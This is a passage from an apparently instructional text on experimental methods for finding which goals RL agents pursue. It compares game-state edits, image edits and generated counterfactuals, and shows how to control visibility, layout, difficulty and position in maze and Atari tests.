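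In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for position. They trained two agents with the same network on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received its position relative to an important object, usually the player. On HackAtari's altered games, the agent given screen positions lost 30% of its score, while the agent given relative positions lost 4%. Much of the brittleness may therefore come from having to learn the same response separately for each part of the screen. Object lists alone don't remove it, since the agent given screen positions had those too.

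### Rewriting the games for graphics chips

Editing a game's memory can't change what is fixed in its program. HackAtari, for example, can remove Kangaroo's monkeys but can't move its ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to rewriting the games, and covers 45 of them. Each game's state is an object with named fields, including the key for its random numbers, so restoring a saved state also restores the random number sequence.

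An experimenter can edit a JAXtari game's rules or its state. Rule edits take effect before the game starts and can, for example, replace the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. State edits run after every step and can, for example, delete any monkeys that have appeared. State edits are easier to write for a single object, but the game's own code runs first and may already have acted on the old value.

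The games run on a GPU, where a PPO agent can train on images for 100 million steps in under an hour. The developers trained agents on 15 unaltered games and tested them on the altered versions. Scores fell under most of the alterations, including those that simplified a game and those that changed only its artwork.

Easy editing also makes it easy to change more than one feature at once. One of the developers' examples replaces Kangaroo's coconuts with fireballs to see whether an agent still dodges them, but the fireballs are also larger, so the edit changes both appearance and size. A clean test would cross the two factors by using coconuts and fireballs in both sizes.

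Other edits change what the agent ought to do. In one version of Bank Heist, the agent loses 500 points for destroying a police car with dynamite, so an agent that correctly learned to destroy police cars in the original game will lose points here. Delfosse and colleagues warn that such edits make comparisons ambiguous, and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules, reward and difficulty separately.

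### Copies and impossible states

A rewritten game never matches the original exactly. Tosch and colleagues had no source code or formal specification to work from, and the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that isn't in the game. They judged their copies by whether agents learned about equally well in both versions, using three algorithms with ten training seeds each. The JAXtari developers also compared learning curves and had people play the two versions side by side.

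An agent trained in one version may not work in the other, even if their learning curves are similar. The JAXtari developers don't expect it to, because small differences in timing or random numbers can be enough to disrupt a policy. Experimenters should therefore train and test in the same simulator. Whether the game is an exact copy then matters little for most questions about what agents learn to pursue. It does matter for questions about a particular agent that trained on the original, and HackAtari is the better choice for those.

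An experimenter who can set any state can also create states that make no sense as tests. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart. At the horizontal angles the agent scored nothing, as any player would, because the ball bounces between the side walls forever. In River Raid, a HackAtari edit straightens the river but still places objects where the old river would have been, so some may be out of reach.

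Results from an unreachable state need careful interpretation, even when the state is sensible. In Amidar, for example, play from the normal start never produces the opening position with a segment already filled in. An agent that fails from that position hasn't learned the general rule "cover the remaining segments", but it may still do well in ordinary play.

### From a lower score to a goal

A fall in score shows that an agent is brittle, but not what goal it pursues. The Intervenidar agent that stood still had lost its skill, so its behaviour is not evidence of a proxy goal. The Kangaroo agents may have scored zero because they had learned to punch monkeys instead of rescuing the baby, or because the missing monkeys confused them so much that they could no longer climb.

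Recording what the agent does can distinguish between these explanations. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire behind three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them and logged where the agent spent its time. An agent that used the shields for cover should have moved towards the remaining one, but this agent stayed in its usual places.

The Pong edit could provide the same kind of evidence. As the ball approaches the agent, the opponent's paddle stays at one height while the ball's height changes. If the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, it should move its own paddle to a wrong height that can be predicted from where the opponent stopped. If the edit only disrupts the agent's play, its misses should not follow this pattern. The final score is about the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to record the heights of both paddles and the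 ball at every step.

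## Editing the image compared with editing the game state

HackAtari's Pong edit stops the opponent's paddle in the game itself, and the picture shows this because the game draws what is in its memory. An experimenter could instead alter only the picture the agent receives. The opponent would then keep moving and returning balls while the agent saw a paddle standing still.

### Where each edit enters

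Each step of a game follows the same causal chain. A drawing function $F$ turns the latent state $s_t$ into an image $o_t$, the agent's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ from the image, and the rules $T$ turn the old state and the action into the next state:

$$o_t=F(s_t),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=T(s_t,a_t).$$

The reward also depends on the state and the action, and the image has no direct effect on it.

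An image edit replaces $o_t$ after the game has drawn it. The current state, the rules and the reward stay the same, so the edit can affect the game only through the agent's action. A state edit replaces $s_t$, and the game then draws the picture from the new state. This changes both what the agent sees and what its actions lead to.

Painting a coin out of the image therefore leaves it collectable, while deleting it from the state removes both the picture and the reward. Crossing the two gives four versions of a level:

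| | Coin in the picture | No coin in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Coin in the state | Ordinary level | Coin painted out: invisible but collectable |
| No coin in the state | Coin painted in: visible but worthless | Coin deleted |

The invisible coin in CoinRun belongs in the top right cell. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a similar test in their 5 by 5 mazes, where an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object before reaching the line about 20% of the time. They therefore took 80%, rather than 100%, as the score of an agent that fully prefers one object.

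### The same coin over one step and over an episode

Suppose a CoinRun agent jumps towards a coin with probability 0.7, and painting the coin out of the image lowers this to 0.2. Deleting the coin from the game state would also lower it to 0.2 if the game then drew the same image, because the agent receives only the image. The two edits are therefore equivalent for a single decision.

Editing the image and editing the game state can have different results over a whole episode. If the coin is painted out and the agent runs into it by accident, the agent earns 10 points and the episode ends. If the coin is deleted, the agent passes through that spot and carries on. If a coin is painted into an empty level, the agent can touch it without collecting it. Touching a coin always ended the episode in training, so the agent has no experience of what to do next.

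An image edit also has to be repeated in every frame, because the game redraws the coin from the state at each step. The painted patch has to follow the coin as the screen scrolls. If the agent receives the last four frames together, the experimenter must edit all four, or the coin will appear in some and not in others. If the agent has memory, the edit must be in place from the start of the episode.

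*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of edit for language-model agents, which receive a list of facts instead of a picture. Before every decision, the experimenters hid one group of facts from the agent, while the full record kept updating. Hiding which objects were already clean cut the success rate on a cleaning task from 0.73 to 0.04. The agent still found the object but kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps.

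### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to explain an agent's behavior. One way to make such a map is to blur or cover small patches of an image and measure how much the network's output changes, so the map is the result of many image edits.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. They gave further evidence for only three claims. For one of these, researchers added a pellet to the image in Ms. Pac-Man, next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to the path, which supported the claim that it had memorised the route. The evidence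 was also consistent with the other two claims.

Atrey and colleagues then used Toybox to test three explanations they had formed by watching saliency maps while agents played. They reasoned that if an agent has learned to recognise something, the map should respond consistently when that thing changes in the game.

| Explanation | State edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels in the wall | Shift the bricks sideways, or move the ball and paddle too | The tunnel's brightness on the map depended on where it was |
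| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset the score, randomise it, freeze it or count it down | Rewards fell by different amounts, but the score stayed about equally bright |
| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or farther away | Brightness hardly depended on distance |

None of the three explanations held up. The score test was more favorable to saliency maps than the other two tests, because the maps marked the score as important and changing it did harm the agent's play. But the maps gave almost no indication of how much harm each change would do. For the maps that work by masking objects, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27.

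These tests don't show that the 43 unsupported claims in the survey are false. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. They also point out that pixel edits could have produced all the Breakout changes. A saliency map concerns the network's response to one input, so such a test requires only a good enough picture.

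### Searching for a picture that changes the action

An experimenter can also work backwards by choosing a different action and looking for the smallest change to the picture that would make the agent take it. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained networks to draw such pictures for Atari games:

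1. An encoder compresses the current frame and discards the information that predicts the agent's action.
2. The method adjusts the agent's internal representation until the agent would prefer the chosen action, and reads off the new action probabilities.
3. A generator draws a frame from the compressed frame and the new probabilities.

Thirty people who were not machine learning experts watched videos of two Space Invaders agents and had to pick the flawed one, which could not see its own ship. After the videos, 17 chose correctly. After also seeing generated pictures, 27 did, and 60% could name the flaw. The flaw was visible in the pictures because the flawed agent's ship never changed position.

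Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each original frame, the experimenters searched 25 million stored frames for the most similar one in which the agent acted differently. Correct answers fell from 19 to 14, though the drop could be due to chance. The real frames often differed from the originals in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell which difference mattered. An edited image that changes only one thing can therefore be more useful, even if it looks slightly unrealistic.

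However, generated pictures can contain serious errors. One Seaquest picture contained two player submarines, which never happens in the game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a Ms. Pac-Man example in which the picture is supposed to explain a move to the left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it.

A picture can also look convincing without having the intended effect. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed generated frames back to the agents and checked which actions they chose. Frames from Olson and colleagues' method produced the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. The *GANterfactual-RL* method, which trains the generator more directly on the agent's choices, achieved 46% to 70%. However, Huber, Demmler and colleagues filled the agent's four-frame input with four copies of the generated frame, so the agent saw an unusual scene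 in which nothing moved. A fair comparison with the original frame would copy that frame four times too.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people recognise an agent's goal. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One was rewarded according to the game's normal score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts, another for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. Participants were asked which object mattered most to each agent. On average, they answered correctly for 1.65 of the three agents with the generated pictures, compared with about 0.8 without them.

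The 2025 survey found only five methods that explain an agent's behaviour with altered states, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations only in simple settings such as gridworlds and Atari. Work on image classifiers has moved on to diffusion models. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts a diffusion model's changes to the regions that affect the classifier's decision, and runs over 30 times faster than the method it is compared with.

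The main problem with using any of these methods for a controlled test is that the generator determines what changes. If it removes a ghost and also shifts a pill, the experimenter can't tell which change altered the agent's action. The generated pictures are a good source of features to test, but the experimenter needs to choose the edit for the test itself.

### Editing what a robot or car sees

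General-purpose image editors let the experimenter choose what to change. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited a robot's camera images with written instructions such as "add a person close to the table". The editor made four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picked the best or rejected them all. Some faults remained. Changing the lighting didn't change the shadows, and an object added to two camera views could have a different shape in each.

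They edited only the first image of each episode, so they didn't have to keep edits consistent across frames. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took on that problem for driving models that explain their decisions in words. If a model's explanation gave a pedestrian as the reason for slowing down, they removed the pedestrian from every frame and camera view, then ran the model again. For one model, this took 1,332 masks for 157 objects. They chose an editing tool that also removes shadows and reflections, and discarded any scene where a trace remained, such as the red glare of a deleted car's taillights.

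These edits show what the agent would do next, but not what would happen afterwards. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind edited the first frame, then had a video model generate the next eight seconds from the robot's commanded movements. In one edited scene, the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, but the robot approached a banana. In many of the strongest policy's failures with new objects, the robot likewise went to something more familiar. The team rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects and found that the video model had ranked the kinds of change by difficulty almost correctly.

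In this method, the video model replaces the rules $T$, so errors in its predictions become errors in the results. It sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, compared nine video models with a physics simulator after deleting, moving or resizing an object, or changing its mass. The models had trouble both changing the motion that depended on the edit and preserving the rest. These were general models without DeepMind's training on robot data, so a specialised model may match the simulator more closely. However, editing the first frame cannot change an object's mass, because a change in mass leaves that frame identical.

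### Telling "does not see it" from "does not seek it"

An agent that runs past a coin may not detect it, or may detect it but have no goal of reaching it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, in the original Procgen maze, shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about 50% of the time and gems about 20% of the time.

The first check is to subtract the agent's input without the coin from its input with the coin. If the result is zero everywhere, the agent cannot see the coin. Otherwise, the experimenter can combine an image edit with a state edit:

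| Coin painted out of the picture | Coin moved off the usual route in the state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions stay the same | Agent keeps to its route | It does not recognise the coin, or ignores it |
| Actions change | Agent leaves its route to get the coin | It sees the coin and seeks it |
| Actions change | Agent gets the coin only by accident | It sees the coin but does not seek it |
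| Actions change | Agent keeps away from the coin | It sees the coin and avoids it |

An agent in the third row might use the coin as a landmark. For example, it might jump whenever a coin is near because the training coin was always next to a wall. If the experimenter edited only the image, the agent would respond strongly, and the experimenter could easily conclude that it was pursuing the coin when it was not.

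The first row remains ambiguous, so the experimenter should repeat the image edit with the coin in many places, including its usual place in training. If the agent responds only when the coin is in its usual place, it can see coins but may not recognise them elsewhere. The test should use the agent's action probabilities rather than its critic's value estimates, because the two can depend on different proxies, as they did in CoinRun.

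### Choosing an edit

Image edits are cheap and work on recordings. They can even work on a robot in use: the method in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (2024) alters regions of the camera image and measures how the robot's planned actions change, without access to the model's weights. State edits need a simulator, but they show what the agent brings about. A short procedure for choosing is:

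1. If the question is about the agent's next action, an image edit can answer it. If it is about where the agent ends up or what it collects, edit the state.
2. If the variable is invisible, such as an object's mass or a rule of the game, edit the state.
3. If a simulator is available, let it draw the picture for an image edit too. Run one copy of the level with the coin and one without, and send the same actions to both. Show the agent the copy without the coin, and count its contacts with the coin in the other.
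4. If there is no simulator, use an image editor and check the pictures as described below.
5. Repeat any surprising result with a state edit or real objects in a few scenes.

### Signs that the picture is outside the agent's range

Covering a coin with a grey square removes the coin but adds a grey square, which the agent has never seen. If its behaviour changes, the square may be the reason. Several signs point to this kind of problem:

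- **An empty edit has an effect.** Passing the picture through the editing software without changing anything should leave the agent's behaviour the same. The experiment with hidden facts included this check, and success stayed at its normal level.
- **An irrelevant edit has as much effect as the real one.** Painting over a patch of background the size of the coin should matter much less than painting over the coin.
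- **The filling matters.** If the agent turns left when the coin is blurred out and right when it is painted over with sky, its response is partly to the filling.
- **The agent's internal representation is far from normal.** Majumdar and colleagues measure this by comparing the network's internal vector for the edited picture, $\phi(o)$, with its vectors for normal pictures $o_i$:

$$d(o)=\min_i\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_i)\rVert}\right).$$

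In the robot experiments, a large average distance to the nearest 5 or 10 normal pictures was taken as a sign that the robot would fail. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. In a test of goals, a large distance is a reason to distrust the agent's choice.

An agent's failure on an edited image does not prove that flawed editing caused the failure, because a real change can be just as unfamiliar to the agent. Changing the height of a real table cut one robot's success rate from about 65% to 10%. If a simulator can draw the same scene as the edited image, the experimenter can show the agent both pictures. For example, a coin can be painted out of one picture, while the game draws the other without the coin. Any difference in the agent's action probabilities between the two pictures comes from the painting.

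## Keeping difficulty, visibility and layout constant

When the game itself draws a coin, the picture contains no stray grey square, but the coin may still be too small for the agent to see, lie at the end of a longer path, or sit in an unfamiliar part of the level. Experimenters call these differences nuisance variables, meaning factors other than the feature under test that an edit can change and that affect behaviour. In maze tests, the main ones are visibility, layout and difficulty.

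### Objects that vanish when the picture shrinks

Replacing one object with another reduces visibility if the new object is thinner, smaller or closer in colour to its background. This happened in the Procgen maze test with the yellow gem and the red line. The game draws the maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. The shrinking hides the line about 50% of the time and the gem about 20%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek based these figures on 100 random levels, in which the objects that remained visible covered between one and four pixels.

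To see how far this could bias the test, imagine an agent with no preference. If it sees only one object, it takes that one, and otherwise it chooses at random. Assume also that the two objects vanish independently of each other:

| What the agent sees | Share of levels | How often it picks the gem | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | half the time | 20% |
| Only the gem | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | always | 40% |
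| Only the line | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | never | 0% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | half the time | 5% |

This agent picks the gem 65% of the time, which looks like a moderate preference. If $v_g$ and $v_l$ are the shares of levels in which the gem and the line are visible, the rate is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(v_g-v_l).$$

This number doesn't depend on whether the objects vanish independently. If they tend to vanish together, the shares of levels with "only the gem" and "only the line" fall by equal amounts, and the total doesn't change.

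It does matter for an agent that has a preference. With independence, an agent that takes the gem whenever it sees one would pick the gem 85% of the time. An agent that takes the line whenever it sees one would still pick the gem 45% of the time, so it would look almost indifferent despite its preference.

The real agent picked the gem 89% of the time, so visibility alone can't explain its behaviour. That test also excluded mazes one-sidedly, which adds to the bias. But if each object blocks the way to the other in a fifth of all mazes, an agent with no preference would still pick the gem only about 74% of the time.

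Training had the same fault, because the training goal was also a line. In many training levels the agent must have been looking for a goal it could not see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as to go to yellow lines. In a test, such an agent sometimes reaches an object by searching, which is not evidence that it prefers that object.

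The picture had smaller faults as well. The gem and the training line were slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made these repairs:

| Repair | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| New pictures of the line and the gem, in pure colours (each colour channel is either 0 or 255) | Stray pixels and mismatched shades |
| A fixed 5 by 5 maze without padding | Objects too small to survive the shrinking |
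| A maze generator that leaves no dead ends | Mazes where the only way to one object is across the other |
| Either object ends the episode, with a different reward for each | Doubt about which object the agent reached first |

The first agent trained after these changes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The visibility fault had therefore weakened the evidence for the original finding but had not caused the preference.

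Objects in different pure colours can differ in visibility. A yellow gem appears in the red and green channels, but a red line appears only in the red one. Procgen's background textures are also brighter in some channels than in others. A plain grey background made every line visible in all three channels. With that background, the difference between red and green lines disappeared, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected, but many more agents lost their skill at the task. Experimenters who equalise visibility therefore need to check that the agents can still do what they learned.

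The experimenter can find levels with a hidden object by again comparing the agent's input with and without each object, and counting the pixels that change in each channel. Levels where either object changes no pixels should be removed, which would leave about 40% of the levels in the original gem and line test. Redrawing the objects or using larger squares is better because it keeps the other 60%.

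### Touching one object on the way to another

An agent that prefers the line may still reach the gem first because the gem is on its route. The rate of this incidental contact was about 20% in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's invisible-object test, so they counted a preference rate of 80% as a full preference.

The same measurement can correct rates below 80%. Let $w$ be the share of episodes in which the agent heads for the gem, and $c$ the chance that it touches the other object first. It reaches the gem first either by heading for it and avoiding the line, or by heading for the line and touching the gem. The observed rate is therefore

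$$p=w(1-c)+(1-w)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{p-c}{1-2c}.$$

With $c=0.2$, an observed 65% becomes $(0.65-0.2)/0.6=75\%$. An observed 50% stays at 50%, and 80% becomes 100%.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The agent heads for one of the two objects from the start of every episode and always reaches one of them.
- Contact is equally likely in both directions. If an agent heading for the line touches the gem with probability $a$, and one heading for the gem touches the line with probability $b$, the formula becomes $w=(p-a)/(1-a-b)$. Measuring $a$ and $b$ takes two tests, with a different object invisible in each.
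- The object that the agent is not seeking neither attracts nor repels it.
- The contact rate is right for the agent in question.

The last assumption needs particular care because Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the 20% on a single agent. If the true rate for another agent were 10%, an observed 65% would be corrected to 69%, and if it were 30%, to 88%. The correction also divides by 0.6, which makes the standard error two thirds larger.

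Some of their agents break the assumption about attraction and repulsion. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background sometimes reached it first more than 80% of the time when the other object was a blue or green line. Putting a rate of 90% into the formula gives 117%, which is impossible. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they perceived it as a wall. A test with an invisible object can't detect this avoidance, because an agent doesn't steer around something it can't see.

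It is better to choose levels where incidental contact is rare. Let $d(x,y)$ be the number of steps between two squares and $s$ the starting square. Object $B$ lies on a shortest path to object $A$ exactly when

$$d(s,B)+d(B,A)=d(s,A).$$

A program can check every level and discard those where one object lies on a shortest path from the start to the other. This can't happen if the two objects are equally far from the start, because the distance between them, $d(B,A)$, is greater than zero. Equal distances therefore remove incidental contact for any agent that takes shortest paths. For agents that wander, the invisible-object test measures how much contact remains.

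### Three distances that predict where the mouse goes

Layout includes the walls, the forks in the path and the positions of the objects among them. Moving the cheese changes where the path to it splits from the path to the corner, which may affect the agent's choice, even if the edit leaves the generator's random draws unchanged so that no wall moves.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues measured this dependence in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

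The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 of them. They dropped mazes with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, and mazes without a "decision square", the place where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. This selection controlled for incidental contact by excluding mazes where the agent would have reached the cheese merely by heading for the corner.

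They then used logistic regression to predict from three distances whether the agent would reach the cheese:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner,
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese,
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The regression's predictions were right in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Using the three distances therefore removed more than a third of that baseline's errors. The agent became less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew.

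Anyone comparing two sets of mazes with this agent would need to account for how close the cheese is to the corner. If yellow cheese happened to lie nearer the corner than white cheese, the agent would get the yellow cheese more often even if it ignored colour.

### Adjusting afterwards or controlling by design

One response is to let the distances vary, record them and include them in the regression with the tested feature. This works on existing results, but Mini and colleagues show where it becomes unreliable.

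Distances in a maze tend to increase together. In one study of 5,239 mazes, two of the distances had a correlation of 0.886. In a regression on two such variables, the variance of each coefficient is $1/(1-0.886^2)\approx4.7$ times what it would be without the correlation. The 5,239 mazes would therefore give about as precise an estimate of either coefficient as roughly 1,100 mazes with uncorrelated distances.

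The coefficients also depend on which other variables are in the regression. With six distances, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was +0.523, which would mean that the agent prefers cheese that looks farther away. With only three distances, it was −0.516. Mini and colleagues chose those three because the signs of their coefficients stayed the same when they refitted the model on different samples and subsets, but this coefficient still changed sign between their two main regressions.

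When repeated on 13 agents that had trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the three-distance regression gave negative coefficients for the number of steps and the distance to the corner every time. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one. There is therefore much stronger evidence that this kind of agent responds to the length of the path than that it responds to how close the cheese looks.

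Adjustment can also correct only for measured variables, and only if the regression has roughly the right form. Suppose distance doesn't affect the agent up to ten steps, but the agent gives up beyond that. A regression that assumes a steady decline would account for only part of this effect, and its estimate for the tested feature could include some of the rest.

Control by design means building levels in which the nuisance variable doesn't differ. Mini and colleagues compare two mazes with the same straight-line distances, but a much longer path from the decision square to the cheese in one of them. The agent was far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. Interpreting this comparison doesn't require regression, but a single pair of mazes could be unusual, so a proper test would use many pairs.

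A design can also separate path length from straight-line distance, up to a point. Suppose the cheese is 3 squares across and 4 up from the decision square, so the straight-line distance is 5. Walls can make the path 7 steps long, or 17. If the cheese is 5 across and 12 up, the straight-line distance is 13, and the path can again be 17 steps:

| | Path of 7 steps | Path of 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
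| Straight-line distance 5 | possible | possible |
| Straight-line distance 13 | impossible | possible |

Comparing the two cells in the top row shows the effect of path length, and comparing the two in the right-hand column shows the effect of straight-line distance. No path is shorter than the straight line, so the fourth cell cannot exist and the design cannot measure the interaction between the two distances.

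Software can search for suitable mazes. *maze-dataset* (Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python library that stores each maze with its solution, filters mazes by any property the user defines, and can require the start or the end to be in a dead end. Generating a small maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which Procgen uses, takes about 2 milliseconds. If one random maze in a hundred met the experimenter's conditions, finding 1,000 suitable mazes would take a little over three minutes. The experimenter would then load the layouts into the simulator that runs the agent.

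Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn that some combinations of conditions, such as requiring loops in the maze and a start and end in dead ends, can leave no valid maze at all. Their library estimates how often a given combination will succeed. Mazes that do pass may still be unlike the ones the agent trained on. An experimenter should report the share that passed and check that the agent still finds a single familiar goal in them.

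It is best to control by design whatever the generator allows, then use regression to adjust for the differences that remain. When those differences are small, a regression with the wrong form biases the results less.

An edit can also remove information about the layout without moving anything. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses 3 by 3 mazes in which an agent fetches a key to open a door in a dividing wall. The door can be at the north end, in the centre or at the south end. In training, the colour of the key and door depended on the door's position, but in the test both were always grey. All the agents were almost perfect in training, but only the one that worked without colours did well in the test. The others may have used colour to tell where the door was, in which case the change to grey removed that information. Before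 changing a colour, the experimenter should check whether it predicted anything about the layout in training.

### Equal paths and equal returns

Difficulty is how much skill and effort it takes to reach an object. An edit can change it by lengthening a path, adding a turn or an enemy, or putting an object out of reach. Episodes then run longer and time out more often, even for agents whose goal is known.

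How much a longer path matters depends on the rewards in training. In *Cheese in the Corner*, with a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is 0.996 for cheese 5 steps away and 0.986 for cheese 15 steps away. Brown and Young used a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 for each step before the goal, so the best return for an object $d$ steps away is

$$0.95^{\,d-1}-0.1\cdot\frac{1-0.95^{\,d-1}}{1-0.95}=3\times0.95^{\,d-1}-2.$$

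The return is 0.44 at 5 steps and −0.54 at 15 steps. An agent that learned from these rewards has a strong reason to take the nearer of two objects, even if it slightly prefers the farther one. The experimenter should therefore equalise the returns as well as check the number of steps. If both objects give the same reward and there are no other penalties, equal path lengths guarantee equal returns.

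A shortest-path solver makes this simple in a gridworld:

1. Compute the number of steps from the starting square to every other square.
2. List the pairs of squares that are equally far away.
3. Keep the pairs whose paths separate early, so that the agent's choice is clear.
4. Among those, prefer pairs with similar straight-line distances and numbers of turns.
5. Put one object on each square of the pair.

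If touching either object ends the episode, the solver normally has to treat one as an obstacle when computing the shortest path to the other, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do with the dish. This makes no difference when both objects are equally far from the agent, because neither is on a shortest path from the agent to the other.

A mirror-symmetric maze, with the mouse starting on the middle line, equalises path lengths, the number of turns and straight-line distances, so the two sides differ only in being left or right. But such mazes are rare among randomly generated mazes, so the agent's skill in them needs checking.

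Unsolvable levels lower every agent's score. Brown and Young avoid this by discarding any maze with an open square that the agent can't reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep unsolvable levels in their main test and use the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest score to expect. That approach also works in games too complex for a solver, provided those agents have learned the task well.

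### Each object alone

Suppose an agent picks the gem over the line in levels where both are visible and equally far away. It may prefer the gem, or it may not recognise the line as anything worth approaching. To find out, the experimenter can run the same levels with only the gem and then with only the line:

| Gem alone | Line alone | What the choice between them means |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches it quickly | Reaches it quickly | A preference between two things it can find |
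| Reaches it quickly | Rarely or slowly | It may not detect the line, or may not seek it at all |
| Rarely or slowly | Reaches it quickly | The same doubt about the gem |
| Rarely or slowly | Rarely or slowly | Little, since it may have lost its skill |

*Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a set of tests for a simulated animal with limbs, uses this order in one of its tasks. At the lower difficulty settings, a Y-shaped maze has food at the end of only one arm. At the higher settings, the other arm has a smaller piece, and the agent has to choose between them. An agent that often misses the single piece isn't ready to be tested on the choice.

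Whether an agent reaches an object quickly should be judged against the same agent's time when the object is invisible. In the 5 by 5 maze, a trained agent took 4 steps on average and a random one took 96. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested agents with a yellow line and a black gem on a black background, which makes the gem invisible, and in mazes where neither object was visible. With nothing to see, a few agents still reached an invisible object in about 38 steps on average. They must have had some efficient way of covering the maze, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not know what it was. An agent that reaches a lone blue line in 38 steps may therefore not have seen it.

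Averages can hide the fact that an agent solves some levels and gets stuck in others. Episodes in that maze last at most 500 steps, so an agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck in the other 40% has a median of 4 steps but a mean of about 200, which is worse than random. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention this possibility but rarely saw it. Reporting the share of timeouts alongside the median makes such cases easy to spot.

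Brown and Young get part of this information from the choice test itself. They treat "reached neither object" as a third competitor with its own Elo score and shift the scale so that this score is zero. A high positive score then means that the agent usually reaches the object, not just that it reaches that object more often than an unpopular alternative. But objects also get positive scores if the agent wanders into them, so this method does not replace tests with a single object and tests with an invisible one.

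### Running each level twice with the objects exchanged

Matching two squares never removes every difference between them. One may be nearer the corner where the cheese was in training, or lie to the right when the agent tends to turn right. The remedy is to run every level twice, first with the gem on square $x$ and the line on square $y$, then with the two swapped, keeping the walls, the starting square and the random numbers the same.

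Brown and Young placed their objects at random, which balances their positions on average. In 100 episodes, one object can still be nearer more often by luck. Exchanging the two objects' positions gives each object exactly the same squares.

Running each test twice, with the gem and the line swapping squares, cancels any advantage a square would give equally to either object, such as a shorter path, a favourable corner or a preferred side. An agent that always goes to square $x$ picks the gem once and the line once, so its preference rate is 50%.

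Swapping the two objects' positions does not cancel differences between the objects themselves. If the line is invisible in half of all levels and the gem in a fifth, an agent with no preference still picks the gem 65% of the time. Bias can also remain if only one of the objects ends the episode, or if one is larger. The swap also does not cancel effects that depend on the combination of object and square, such as a red line that disappears against a reddish patch of background while the gem is visible everywhere.

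A large positional advantage can also hide a real preference. Suppose the agent's preference for the gem adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, and square $x$ is so much nearer that it adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever object is there. The agent then picks the gem with probability $\sigma(1+3)=98\%$ when it is on $x$ and $\sigma(1-3)=12\%$ when it is on $y$. The average is 55%, compared with $\sigma(1)=73\%$ if the squares were equally good. Exchanging the objects removes the bias towards one of them, but the preference looks much weaker than it is. The experimenter should therefore match the distances before exchanging the objects.

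An average of 50% can have several causes, and the results for individual levels tell them apart:

| Agent | Preference rate for the gem | Goes to the same square both times |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% of levels |
| Always chooses by position | 50% | 100% of levels |
| Consistently wants the gem in half the levels and the line in the rest | 50% | 0% of levels |
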